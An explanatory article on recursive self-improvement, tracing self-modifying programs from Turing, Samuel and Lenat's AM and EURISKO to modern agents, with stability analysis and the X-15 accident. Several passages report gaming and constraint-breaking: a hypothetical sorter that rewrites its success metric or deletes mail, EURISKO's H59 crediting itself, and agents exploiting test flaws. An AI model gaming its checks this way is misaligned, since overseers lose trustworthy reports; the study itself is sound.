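# Recursive self-improvement: can programs that rewrite their own heuristics be stable, and when do they count as artificial intelligence?

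## What does it mean for a program to rewrite its own heuristics?

Recursive self-improvement is when a computer program makes lasting changes to itself that improve its results and also alter how it makes later changes. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the British statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual task could also design better machines, since designing machines is one of those tasks. The idea remained speculation for decades. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, argues that the leading AI systems now program, do mathematics and work coherently for long enough to make recursive self-improvement plausible, and that researchers still lack clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes.

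The basic parts of such a process are easier to see in a much humbler program.

### A mail sorter that changes its own rules

A program that sorts email might keep a list of words with points: 2 for "free", 2 for "discount" and minus 1 for "invoice". It adds up the points for the listed words in each message and moves the message to the junk folder if the total is above 3. This is a heuristic, a rule of thumb that guides a program's choices without guaranteeing the right answer. For example, the program would junk a friend's message about a free concert and a discount on the train.

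When the owner drags the friend's letter back to the inbox, the sorter stores the words in the letter, the folder it had picked and the folder the owner picked. These entries make up its interaction record, the stored data of a program's past actions, their circumstances and their results. Each night a short routine uses the new entries to take half a point off every listed word in a letter the sorter wrongly junked, and to add half a point to every listed word in junk that got through. This routine is the update rule, the procedure that turns the interaction record into changed heuristics. After one night, "free" and "discount" are worth 1.5 points each. Their total is now exactly 3, so the friend's next letter stays in the inbox.

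The sorter has modified itself, even though it could change only three numbers and its code is the same as before. Self-modification here means any lasting change that a program makes to its own heuristics, code, notes or weights (the numbers inside a trained neural network that determine its behaviour). The change need not be an improvement. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) gives the example of computer viruses that rewrite their own code to evade detection software but still do the same thing.

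### The ladder of rewritable parts

A present-day agent has far more to rewrite than a list of words. It consists of a language model, which is a neural network trained to continue text, and a scaffold of prompts, tools, tests and code that lets the model act. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (Yang, 2026) arranges the changeable parts in six levels and gives a typical risk for each. The examples below use a hypothetical agent that handles its owner's mail.

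| What changes | Example | Risk, in Yang's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The current answer | The agent redrafts a reply before sending it | Low |
| Stored notes | It records that the owner dislikes long replies | Low to moderate |
| Skills | It saves a script that pulls dates out of invitations | Moderate |
| Prompts and steering code | It rewrites the instructions on when to ask the owner first | Moderate to high |
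| Weights | It trains its language model further on past corrections | High |
| The update rule | It changes how it proposes, picks or searches for all such changes | High to very high |

The risk column is one author's judgement in a design proposal that reports no implementation, so the order is worth more than the labels.

A program that redrafts a reply has not modified itself, because nothing from the redrafting remains when the next message arrives. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes this its main distinction between systems. Some systems use feedback received during use to change a persistent or semi-persistent state, such as memory or weights. Others use more computation on the current question, through extra attempts, searches or tools, and typically keep nothing afterwards. The two categories overlap somewhat, because a system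 can use the extra computation to find better answers and then train itself on them.

The evaluator also belongs on the ladder, and is probably its most delicate part. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) treats a change to the evaluator, or to the definition of success, as a separate kind of change. The mail sorter counts every correction as an error. If it could rewrite that rule to count only corrections made within the hour, its error rate would immediately fall, even though it sorted no letters more accurately. Yang would keep the evaluator's policy, the agent's permissions, the audit records and the means of shutting the agent down entirely out of the agent's reach.

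### When improvement becomes recursive

Ordinary self-improvement applies the same update rule over and over. It becomes recursive when a retained change alters how later changes are produced, and the results get better. Yang writes one round of improvement as

$$A' = I(A, D, B),$$

where $A$ is the current agent, $D$ its stored experience, $B$ a limited budget of resources, $I$ the improvement procedure and $A'$ the agent that comes out. As long as $I$ stays the same, the agent improves without recursion, however many rounds it goes through. Recursion begins when an accepted change alters $I$ itself, or the range of candidates that $I$ can effectively reach. An agent that asks itself the same fixed question after every task ("what went wrong?") does not qualify.

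In the mail sorter, the half-point step is part of $I$. Suppose the nightly routine also counts the corrections that follow each revision, detects that the same words keep gaining and losing points, and permanently cuts the step to a quarter of a point. This changes every later revision, which satisfies half of the definition. The other half requires that the owner have fewer letters to move than with the old step.

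Even a stored note can change how an agent makes its later changes, as "try each new rule on last month's mail before keeping it" does, so a part's place on the ladder does not determine whether it belongs to the improvement mechanism. *Who Improves the Robot?*, a 2026 paper, similarly sorts a robot's software by use. It counts a library of skills that the robot calls on during its task as part of the system that does the task. A change to the improvement mechanism must alter, for example, its objective, update rule or selection criterion, and must persist into later rounds.

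Claims of a better improvement procedure are much more common than good tests of one. Chen and colleagues examined 114 studies from a fixed search of research preprints in October 2026. Of the 26 that claimed a better improvement procedure, 23 reported some related comparison, but only 4 ran an earlier and a later procedure from the same starting point with the same budget. Without that comparison, a good final score is hard to interpret because the later procedure usually starts from a better system. A fair test for the sorter would run the half-point and quarter-point routines on the same month of mail, both starting with the first night's word list.

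Some uses of the term "recursive self-improvement" are stricter or looser than this definition. Yampolskiy requires a truly recursive system to escape diminishing returns and make ever larger improvements, and in 2015 he knew of no working example. He would count inventing a faster kind of memory, but not buying more memory. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) reports that people who build software agents now use the term for loops that rewrite prompts, tools or memory while the language model stays frozen. Such a loop can meet the definition used here if the rewritten parts shape later rewriting, even if the gains eventually stop.

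### Turing on rules that change

Alan Turing described programs that modify themselves before anyone had a machine on which to try the idea. His *Lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine* (1947) concerned a computer that Britain's National Physical Laboratory was planning to build. He answered the remark that computers can only do what people instruct them to do by saying that this was how people had used them so far. He imagined a machine whose instruction tables (its programs) "might on occasion, if good reason arose, modify those tables". After some time the instructions might be unrecognisable, yet the machine would still be doing worthwhile calculations, perhaps getting the results its makers first wanted much more efficiently. Turing compared it to a pupil who had learnt much from his master and added much more by his own work. He thought that at that point "one is obliged to regard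 the machine as showing intelligence".

Turing did not think it was enough for a machine to be able to alter its own instructions. He wanted a machine that learns from experience, and he said that letting it alter its instructions would supply the mechanism for this but "does not get us very far". He was not much impressed by a program that won at chess by rule of thumb. He also warned against expecting a machine to build up a great many instruction tables unaided, since no person adds very much to the body of knowledge either.

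Three years later, Turing (1950) asked how a learning machine can change its rules. A machine's rules should describe completely how it will react, whatever its history and whatever changes it undergoes, so they hold for all time. Turing accepted this premise, but answered that the rules that change in learning are "of a rather less pretentious kind, claiming only an ephemeral validity".

In the mail sorter, for example, the points for each word are ephemeral, and the nightly routine that adjusts them stays fixed. In the recursive version, the size of the step is also ephemeral, and whatever adjusts it stays fixed. One can keep making higher rules revisable in this way, but some procedure always carries out the revision, and every procedure ultimately depends on the processor's fixed way of executing instructions.

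Turing suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States without explaining it. The natural reading is that Congress passes and repeals laws while the Constitution stays in place. But the Constitution also sets out how it can be amended, so the parallel also covers the recursive case, in which even fairly basic rules change by a procedure set beforehand.

The safety the unchanging part provides depends on what it contains. If it caps each correction at half a point, one letter can do only limited harm. If it contains only the processor's instruction set, the program can turn into almost any other program. Turing gives a good example of a useful boundary. A system of logic permits a very large number of moves at each step. The rules of thumb for choosing among them make "the difference between a brilliant and a footling reasoner", while the soundness of the reasoning depends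 on the logic. He expected a machine to produce some of these rules of thumb itself. A machine that can rewrite only these rules will not start proving falsehoods, though it may waste a great deal of time.

Later designers set different limits on what a program could rewrite. Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, a program of the early 1980s, let heuristics revise other heuristics. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design, can rewrite any part of its own software once it has proved that the rewrite would be useful.

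### Four senses of stability

Such a program can be stable in four senses, and the mail sorter can fail in each of them separately.

*Bounded behaviour* means that small changes in data or rules do not produce ever larger swings in what the program does. Suppose the owner wants job offers but not sales offers, and the sorter judges letters only by the word "offer", which starts at 4 points. A badly written update rule changes that score by 2 points at the first correction and doubles the step after each one. When the sorter junks a job offer, the rule lowers the score to 2. When a sales offer then gets through, the rule raises it to 6. The next two corrections take it to minus 2 and then to 14, even though the letters are as ordinary as the earlier ones.

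*Convergence* means that successive rewrites become smaller and approach a settled program. With the original half-point step, "offer" can go back and forth between 3 and 3.5 for years, so it stays bounded but never settles. Yampolskiy describes a process that does settle, in which the makers of a program that speeds up other programs run it on itself. As an illustration, the first run might gain 20 percent, the second 3 percent, and after a few more rounds there would be no gain. Convergence does not show that the resulting program is good. A sorter that halved its step after every correction would settle, but it would still misfile one kind of offer or the other, because it cannot distinguish them by that single word.

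*Retention* means that a rewrite preserves the abilities the program already had. For a year, the sorter handles the owner's bank statements correctly. Then many forged statements arrive, the owner marks them as junk, and the sorter raises the points for "account" and "statement" until it treats the real statements as junk too.

*Preserved constraints* are limits and goals that held before a rewrite and still hold after it. Suppose the owner has forbidden the sorter to delete anything, but a later version, free to rewrite its code, deletes junk on arrival. Corrections fall sharply because nobody can drag back a deleted letter, so this version has the best score yet by the sorter's own count, even though it violates the owner's constraint.

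The deleting sorter may be completely settled and may fluctuate no more than before, so calling it "stable" could be true in those two senses but badly misleading in a third. The following sections therefore specify which sense of "stable" applies.

### One program, or a laboratory

Much of the current talk of recursive self-improvement is about companies using their present AI models to help build the next ones, rather than about a program that rewrites itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that AI agents, people, automated tests and computers can together produce improvement without any single AI rewriting itself, and that AI doing a growing share of the work does not by itself demonstrate a sustained process. Yampolskiy calls this mixed arrangement "indirect" and reserves "direct" for a system that is responsible for all its own modifications. According to ABC News'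 *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), some companies apply the term "recursive self-improvement" to any feedback from AI into the improvement of models, while others apply it only to AI that improves models with full autonomy.

The best recent figure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In November 2026 it estimated that Anthropic, which makes Claude, was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026) gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times, with about 80 percent of the speed-up attributed to the use of AI in the company's own research. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. The company's researchers use the models mainly as assistants. According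 to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, whose reply appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR's view is that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, considers this less novel. In September he told the Associated Press that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. In his view, attempts to have AI models train and improve new ones had brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps. METR's estimate is consistent with his view, since many small contributions could double the pace of work while people still made the creative leaps.

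The difference between the two cases has practical consequences for stability. A laboratory's new model is separate from the old one, so staff can compare the two for weeks before releasing the new one. A program that rewrites itself may start using a change immediately, and the earlier version is lost unless someone has arranged to keep a copy.

Can a program that rewrites its own heuristics, and perhaps its own update rule, remain stable, and in which of the four senses? And how much heuristic capacity does a program need before it counts as artificial intelligence? Answering one question does not answer the other. The mail sorter with its three words fits some broad definitions of AI, but few people would call it intelligent, even if it were stable in all four senses. A system that clearly counts as AI might still lose its constraints the next time it rewrites itself.

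## What happened to the first programs that learned their own heuristics?

Programs much like the mail sorter existed by the mid-1950s. Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer, finished a checkers program that learned from its own games in 1955 and showed it on television the next year. Two decades later Douglas Lenat wrote AM, which used rules of thumb to look for new mathematical concepts, and then EURISKO, which also looked for new rules of thumb. All three programs worked up to a point, and both men were unusually frank in writing about what went wrong.

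### Samuel's checkers player

*Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) described a program that looked a few moves ahead, scored the positions it could reach and worked back to the best move, assuming the opponent would always choose the most damaging reply. The score was a weighted sum of board features, such as how many moves each side had available, and these features and their weights were the program's heuristic.

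Samuel tried two ways of learning. In the simpler one, the program stored positions from its games together with their scores. If it searched three moves ahead and reached a stored position whose score came from another three-move search, it was effectively looking six moves ahead, and it could store the better score for next time. To keep the memory tape from filling up, Samuel gave each position an age, which rose over time but halved whenever the program used the position. The program discarded positions that grew too old. With about 53,000 positions on tape, the program played very good openings, but its middle game had hardly improved. Samuel rated it a better-than-average novice and estimated that a much better middle game would take at least 20 times as many positions.

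The instability arose in the other method, which changed the scoring formula itself. Samuel had the program play against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha revised its formula during the game, while Beta kept the same one. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's formula. If Beta won, Alpha got a black mark, and after three black marks the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero to get it out of what was presumably a dead end.

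Alpha needed some measure of how good a position had been, and the only one available was the formula it was trying to improve. Samuel got around this by relying on the search, since a crude formula matters less the further ahead the program looks. After each move, the program compared the score it had given the earlier position with the score that a fresh look-ahead now produced. He called the difference delta. For each term in the formula, the program kept a running correlation $C$ between the sign of the term's contribution and the sign of delta:

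$$C_N = C_{N-1} + \frac{s - C_{N-1}}{N},$$

where $s$ is 1 if the two signs agree and minus 1 if they differ, and $N$ roughly counts the observations. The term with the strongest correlation received the largest weight, and the others received weights smaller by powers of two.

The program could also replace terms. Of its 38 terms, 16 were active and 22 were in reserve. After each move, the program gave a mark to the active term with the lowest correlation. When a term had eight marks, the program moved it to the bottom of the reserve list and replaced it with the term at the top. Samuel had to supply all 38 terms himself because he knew of no satisfactory way for the program to invent them.

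An early version of Samuel's program compared a score computed before it adjusted its weights with one computed afterward. Part of the difference came from the adjustment itself, so the program kept correcting for its own corrections. Samuel compared the resulting oscillations to those in an electrical circuit with a long delay in its feedback loop. He removed them by recomputing the old score with the new weights before each comparison. New terms also caused violent swings, because after one observation a term's correlation is always 1 or minus 1. Samuel therefore started the observation count $N$ at 16, so that the first observation moved the correlation by only a sixteenth.

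Alpha was still unstable in a test of 28 games. It won 16 and lost 12, and at least 20 different terms held the largest weight at one time or another. Two of them regained the largest weight with their signs reversed, so the program rewarded what it had earlier penalised. Samuel concluded that the learning worked, and surprisingly fast, but was "quite erratic and none too stable".

He then made four changes:

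- Because bad play by the opponent often fooled the program, it now made smaller corrections when a position turned out better than expected.
- New terms entered every 32 moves instead of every 8.
- The program waited for delta to grow large enough before it assigned credit, so that a spectacular move no longer took all the credit from the quiet moves that had prepared it.
- Beta adopted Alpha's formula only after Alpha had won a majority of games, since a single win could be luck.

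In the next 28 games Alpha won 18, drew 6 and lost 4. The program now seemed extremely stable, though perhaps a little slower to learn at first. The two series are not strictly comparable, partly because a programming error disabled the handover to Beta during part of the second. Samuel also warned that he had played too few games to show that the procedure was completely stable.

The checkers player's behaviour was not bounded at first, and Samuel largely fixed this, but he did not show that the program converged. He capped $N$ at 256 so that recent games would keep some influence, which meant that a single observation could always shift a correlation by up to 1/128. Retention depended mostly on Beta, which held the last winning formula while Alpha experimented.

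The program kept to its goal because Samuel fixed the weight of one term, piece advantage, so that the learning procedure could not change it. Piece advantage is the difference in the number of pieces on each side. Without this fixed term, he noted, the program might have kept only terms that never vary, such as the number of squares on the board. Such a formula would predict its own later scores perfectly but be useless for playing checkers. He also pointed out that with the sign of the term reversed, the program would have become better and better at give-away checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces.

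Samuel later replaced the weighted sum with tables that scored combinations of features. He reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* that the program improved greatly but still could not outplay masters.

### AM and the agenda

With AM, Lenat attempted the inventing that Samuel had left out. His Stanford doctoral thesis, *AM* (Lenat, 1976), describes a program that started with 115 simple concepts from set theory, such as equality and union. Each concept had about 25 slots for its definition, examples, generalisations, worth and so on, most of them blank. About 250 heuristics guided the program in filling in the blanks.

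AM's heuristics added tasks to an agenda, which listed each task with the reasons for doing it. A heuristic might propose finding examples of a concept, and if another heuristic proposed the same task for a different reason, the task's priority rose. AM took the task with the highest priority, carried it out with whatever heuristics applied, added any new tasks that came up, and started again. Because the heuristics generated AM's search space, removing one made the space smaller. In a typical chess program, by contrast, the rules of the game generate the moves and heuristics prune them.

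The program used its heuristics to get from multiplication to prime numbers. One heuristic was to consider the inverse of any interesting operation, which led it from multiplication to finding a number's divisors. Another was to look at the inputs that give an operation's most extreme results, which led it to the numbers with the fewest divisors, the primes. The same heuristic also led it to numbers with unusually many divisors, and Lenat found these interesting enough to write what amounts to a mathematics article about them.

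AM rediscovered the natural numbers and basic arithmetic, and arrived at multiplication in four separate ways. It conjectured that every number has a unique factorisation into primes, and it rediscovered Goldbach's conjecture (every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes). It had no way to prove its conjectures, and Lenat did not claim that it had discovered any previously unknown mathematics purely on its own.

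AM then stopped making progress in number theory, and it never mastered remainders, greatest common divisors or exponentiation. Lenat attributed this to heuristics often being "compiled hindsight". AM's 250 rules came from experience with the concepts it started with, but to study numbers it needed rules about numbers. It had great difficulty producing any, and its performance fell as it moved further from its starting concepts.

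AM was largely stable, but mainly because its heuristics stayed much as Lenat had written them. It did not converge, because it had no goal that could end its search. It kept adding concepts until it ran out of memory, which in practice took a couple of hours of computing.

### Heuristics that act on heuristics

Lenat's proposed remedy was to have the program explore heuristics too. *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) added two steps to AM's model of discovery. The program should occasionally derive new heuristics from its experience and, more rarely, change how it represents its knowledge. EURISKO was Lenat's attempt to build such a program.

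Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes a program of the same name that stored everything as units, which are records with named slots. Many units had a worth between 0 and 1000. The unit for an energy gun, a weapon in a war game, had two worth scores. One measured how useful the gun was on a ship, and it fell from 500 to 100 as ships carrying the gun kept losing simulated battles. The other measured how useful the unit was to EURISKO as data. It fell from 500 to 400 after the program spent time looking for analogies between the gun and other weapons and found little.

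Heuristics were units too, so one heuristic could rewrite another. In one run, a heuristic led EURISKO to generalise any operator that it had often used with success. EURISKO applied this to H12, a heuristic whose relevance test joined several conditions with AND, and replaced the AND with OR. The new version passed its relevance test much more often but was actually relevant no more often than before. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake, such as one against ever replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions. Most of these were likely to be too sweeping, so the program followed each only some of the time and recorded how well it worked. It permanently kept one of them and a variant of another.

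EURISKO's learning was recursive in form, because a retained heuristic changed how the program produced later ones. The evidence that this improved its results is weaker. The closest thing to a test was a simulation of evolving animals, which made almost no progress with random mutations but progressed quickly when heuristics guided the mutations. But Lenat's account gives no figures, and beating random mutation is easier than beating an earlier version of the same guided procedure.

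EURISKO also stored its own control loop as units of editable data. The loop selected a topic, task or heuristic, carried it out, and reviewed what happened. This format let the program explain what it was doing and detect when a rule was taking too long or when it was probably stuck in an endless loop. Lenat originally chose it so that EURISKO could improve its own control code, but he reported that this "has always resulted in bugs". He attributed the bugs to the program's limited knowledge of programming and learning.

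EURISKO had similar trouble with the rest of its code. It found that EQ, a quick test of whether two things are the same object in memory, could sometimes replace EQUAL, a slower test of whether they have the same contents. It went through its own code swapping one for the other, which occasionally helped, but most of the swaps to the quicker test introduced errors. Later it singled out atoms, the basic symbols of LISP, and could then overwrite part of their internal structure and wreck the environment it was running in. Lenat found this hard to prevent once the program was capable of it. He described large programs as being in "a kind of unstable equilibrium", in which almost any random change produces an error. This was a failure of bounded behaviour, since swapping one word could bring down the whole system, and of retention, since a program that has wrecked its environment can no longer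 do what it did before.

### The heuristic that took the credit

One of the first heuristics EURISKO made, H59, quickly rose to a worth of nearly 999. Lenat and his colleagues were excited but could not at first see what it did so well. After watching it, they found that whenever the program made a new conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. EURISKO rewarded heuristics for the discoveries credited to them, so H59 gained its high worth without discovering anything.

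Lenat found this kind of trick particularly hard to stop because heuristics had full access to EURISKO's code, including any safeguard he might write there. He eventually set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the program could not modify. Samuel had prevented his program from changing piece advantage from the start, whereas Lenat gave up full self-modification only after a heuristic had exploited it. Present-day agents that exploit flaws in their tests pose the same problem on a larger scale.

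Another heuristic was to delete all machine-made heuristics, on the ground that they were terrible. By luck, EURISKO deleted that heuristic among the first. If it had deleted them in a different order, it might have lost much of what it had learned.

H59 shows that EURISKO did not preserve constraints as it changed itself, and the self-deleting heuristic shows how easily it could lose heuristics. We can't tell from these runs whether EURISKO would ever have converged, because Lenat did not let it run long enough without intervening.

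### The naval fleets

EURISKO's best-known success came in the Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron tournament, a war game in which each player had a trillion imaginary credits to spend on a fleet of futuristic ships. The rules ran to more than a hundred pages. A fleet could include up to 100 different ships, each with about 50 settings, so there were far too many possible designs to try them all. Lenat described the game by hand in 146 units. EURISKO then designed fleets, simulated battles between them and tried to turn the differences between winners and losers into design rules.

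Lenat started EURISKO with a fleet of about 20 large, fast ships, close to what most other entrants brought and what the game's designers had calculated to be best. EURISKO ended with 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical battle, the first exchange of fire destroyed about 15 of EURISKO's ships and 5 of the enemy's 20. By the fourth exchange, the enemy had one ship left and EURISKO had 46. The fleet won the 1981 tournament, although nobody connected with the program had played the game before.

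The organisers changed the rules to close the loopholes, which made many of EURISKO's designs illegal or useless. Most of its general heuristics about the game still held. One of these, to choose values that were nearly but not quite extreme, led to a ship with almost no defences that played a key role in the next fleet. EURISKO won again in 1982 with ships that were mostly very fast and had no armour.

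Lenat did not claim that EURISKO had learned much about naval warfare. Under the game's rules, a hit on the crew reduced its size to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. This is a good way to win a tournament, but it is of no use to a real navy.

The work was also far from automatic. EURISKO used about 1,300 hours of computer time, and roughly every 12 hours Lenat reviewed the results, deleted heuristics he thought wrong or undesirable, and rewarded those he understood and liked. He estimated that he deserved about 60 percent of the credit for the win and the program 40 percent, and thought that neither could have won alone. His involvement matters for judging EURISKO's stability, because he was regularly repairing the program. Its record shows what the two could do together, and probably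 overstates what the program could have done unattended.

EURISKO's results in mathematics were more modest. In about 500 hours it considered a thousand new concepts. Two hundred of them proved interesting, including 11 valuable new heuristics and 7 useful new kinds of slot. None of the heuristics was both powerful and specific to set theory or number theory.

### Why did AM work at all?

AM impressed many people, but Ritchie and Hanna (1984) found its techniques somewhat obscure. In *AM*, a critique that shares its main title with Lenat's thesis, they used the program as a case study to argue that researchers in artificial intelligence were building large, impressive-looking programs without always stating clearly what theory the programs contained. This gave others little to build on.

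Lenat agreed with the moral, though he wished they had picked someone else's program. He conceded some sloppiness. For example, the roughly 250 heuristics in the thesis corresponded to about 150 pieces of code, some of them very big. But he maintained that the control structure worked as he had described it, and that the obscure parts, which wrote and tested tiny LISP programs, were central to how AM worked.

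The journal printed Lenat's longer answer, *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, written with Brown, directly after the critique. Lenat and Brown asked where the meaning of such a program's discoveries resides, and argued that representation plays a crucial part. Lenat had set out the details in his account of EURISKO. AM defined each concept by a short LISP program that tested whether something was an example of it. The test for a set of sets, for instance, checked that a thing was a set and that each of its members was a set. If AM replaced "set" with "list" throughout, it got a test for a list of lists, which is also a sensible concept. AM was therefore exploring the space of short LISP programs. Because LISP has deep roots in mathematics, many useful mathematical ideas are short programs in it, and even a fairly blind edit had a good chance of producing one.

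This also explains AM's decline. As its concepts grew more complex, their definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and the same edits seldom produced anything useful. Editing heuristics worked even less well, because each had an IF part and a THEN part, many of them more than a page of code, and LISP is not especially suited to expressing rules of thumb. When Lenat first let heuristics edit one another, the results were nearly always useless and often harmful.

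To fix this, Lenat split the IF and THEN parts into dozens of specialised slots. For instance, many heuristics printed something just before they finished, so he created a slot for final printing and moved those commands into it. As the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, the same kinds of edits as before began to produce valuable heuristics again. EURISKO could also add new slots itself, and it added about one for every seven heuristics it found.

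The argument is persuasive, but the evidence for it is informal. Lenat changed many things over six years, so the shorter code may not fully explain the results. He admitted that it was circular to explain AM and EURISKO by criteria he had drawn from those programs. As late as 1987, the computer scientist Tom Dietterich wrote in a mailing-list message that the exact reasons for AM's success and eventual failure "have not been established". He recalled that Lenat had originally credited the search heuristics (Dietterich 1987, *Lenat's AM program*).

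The best check came from Kenneth Haase at MIT, who rebuilt much of the machinery as a program called Cyrano. His prototype reproduced about half of AM's reported performance. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1986) called Lenat and Brown's account correct but incomplete. He pointed out that in AM's starting language, multiplication was one edit away and finding divisors only five edits away, so an exhaustive search would eventually have reached both. He was more impressed that AM defined concepts such as number and prime, then used them as vocabulary for its next discoveries.

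For this to continue, a program must be able to build on its own new concepts, and at one crucial point AM could not. It had a procedure called CANONIZE, which looked for a standard form for things that were alike in some respect. Given lists of the same size, CANONIZE replaced every item with the letter T, so any two lists of three items became T, T, T. These rows of T's were AM's numbers, and all its number theory rested on them. But CANONIZE could recognise only a handful of ways lists can differ, such as the order of their items, and it could do nothing further with a row of identical T's. A sequel, *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987), notes that AM used the procedure only once, and that it was Lenat who named the result "Numbers" and so supplied part of its meaning.

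EURISKO's heuristics about heuristics were meant to adapt the program's methods as its concepts changed. Haase thought they had failed to do this by themselves. The ones that lasted expressed general patterns that hold in many fields, and he preferred to build such patterns in from the start. He still wanted a program to study and revise its own methods, because a search can keep running after it has stopped finding anything worthwhile. Lenat moved towards giving programs far more knowledge at the outset, an approach that he and Edward Feigenbaum later argued for together. Haase's alternative remained unproven, since in 1987 Cyrano was not yet developed enough to show how a program should choose among the many new concepts it could form.

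## When does a loop of self-revision settle, stall or diverge?

Samuel stopped the swings in his checkers program mostly by trial and error. Feedback loops like his can also be analyzed mathematically, and the simplest case shows how a program can ruin itself through a series of changes that each seemed to help.

Take a program that estimates how many hours a certain job takes. After each job it corrects the estimate in proportion to its error, and the error then follows

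$$e(t+1) = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,e(t).$$

Here $e(t)$ is the error after $t$ rounds, the step size $\eta$ sets how large a correction the program makes, and $\lambda$ is how strongly the error responds to a correction. When $\lambda$ is 1, a step size of 0.5 halves the error every round. With a step size of 1.9, the program overshoots, so an estimate that was 1 hour too high becomes 0.9 hours too low, then 0.81 hours too high, and the error keeps shrinking towards zero. With a step size of 2.1, it overshoots by more each time, and the error goes from 1 to −1.1 to 1.21. In general, the error shrinks when $\eta\lambda$ is between 0 and 2, and grows when it is below 0 or above 2.

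### A program that tunes its own step size

Now the program changes its own step size, $\eta$, which starts at 0.5. The error starts at 1. After each round, the program raises $\eta$ by 20 percent if the error fell and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

| Round | Step size | Error multiplied by | Size of the error afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.056 |
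| 4 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.0076 |
| 5 | 1.04 | −0.04 | 0.00028 |
| 6 | 1.24 | −0.24 | 0.000068 |
| 7 | 1.49 | −0.49 | 0.000034 |
| 8 | 1.79 | −0.79 | 0.000027 |
| 9 | 2.15 | −1.15 | 0.000031 |

For the first five rounds this is recursive self-improvement on a tiny scale, since each change to the step size makes the next correction better. The error keeps shrinking until round eight, then grows by about 15 percent a round from round nine. Because the error no longer falls, the program then stops raising the step size, but it has no rule for lowering it. The growth is easy to miss at first because the error stays below 0.001 until round 34 and passes its starting value of 1 only in round 84.

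The program changed its step size only after measuring a fall in the error, but it never checked whether the error had fallen faster than with the previous step size. It removed 96 percent of the error in round five and only 76 percent in round six, so the change between those rounds was already a mistake. Chen and colleagues found that researchers who claim a better improvement procedure seldom make this comparison either.

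One repair is to halve the step size whenever the error rises. The step size then drops to 1.07 after round nine, and the error shrinks about 80-fold over the next five rounds. The error rises in the last of those rounds because the step size has climbed past 2 again. The step size never settles, and about one round in five makes the estimate worse, but the estimate keeps improving overall.

This works only while $\lambda$ stays fairly constant. If $\lambda$ doubles while the step size is 1.86, the error nearly triples in one round before the program can react. One such round is a minor problem when the program is estimating working hours.

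### Adaptive control and the X-15

For an aircraft it can be fatal. In a flight controller, the step size corresponds to the gain, which sets how far the controller moves the control surfaces in response to an error. The same movement turns the aircraft more or less depending on its speed and the density of the air, so $\lambda$ changes constantly. Hovakimyan, a control engineer at the University of Illinois, notes in lecture slides that designers in the early 1950s could not find one fixed gain that worked for an autopilot at every altitude and speed. They turned to adaptive control, in which the controller adjusts its own parameters in flight.

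One such controller, the MH-96, flew on the third of NASA's three X-15 rocket planes. It compared how fast the plane was turning with how fast it should have been turning, and multiplied the difference by a gain. It also monitored its own output for oscillations in the frequency range where instability usually began, around one every two seconds. It lowered the gain if these grew past a threshold and raised it otherwise. This was much the same rule as that of the repaired program above, and for the same reason the MH-96 stayed near the edge of instability. It usually worked well. Pilots generally rated the plane as good as the other two or better, especially during re-entry, and engineers did not have to work out a schedule of gains beforehand.

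On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams flew this plane on its 65th flight. Barshi, Statler and Orr give the sequence to the second in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. A minute after launch, at about 90,000 feet, the motor of an experiment on the right wingtip began to arc and disturbed the plane's electrical system for nearly three minutes. The plane drifted off its heading, and just under four minutes into the flight Adams reported that he was in a spin. After three turns the plane came out of the spin into an upside-down dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 entered a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation, and drove the control surfaces back and forth between their limits as fast as they could move. The plane began to break up 17 seconds after that, and Adams died.

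The loads from these oscillations destroyed the aircraft. Engineers already knew that the MH-96 tended to oscillate when its gain was near the maximum, but the controller was not the only cause of the accident. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the arcing triggered the accident, that ground control could very likely have saved the flight by aborting when the malfunctions appeared, and that Adams would probably have prevented the oscillations if he had switched the MH-96 off when he took manual control. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) also stresses how failures of the electrical power, the instruments and the controller affected the pilot's decisions. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) reports that, when NASA reviewed the accident in 2014, it was still the only one in aerospace to have killed a crew member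 on a craft with adaptive flight control.

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, a 2008 conference paper, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky used simulations to test whether a better adaptive controller could have saved the plane. They modelled the electrical disturbance as an 80 percent loss of effectiveness in one of the plane's control surfaces. With a reconstruction of the MH-96, the simulated plane drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, went into a spinning dive and developed a limit cycle. Unlike the real plane, it did not come out of its spin.

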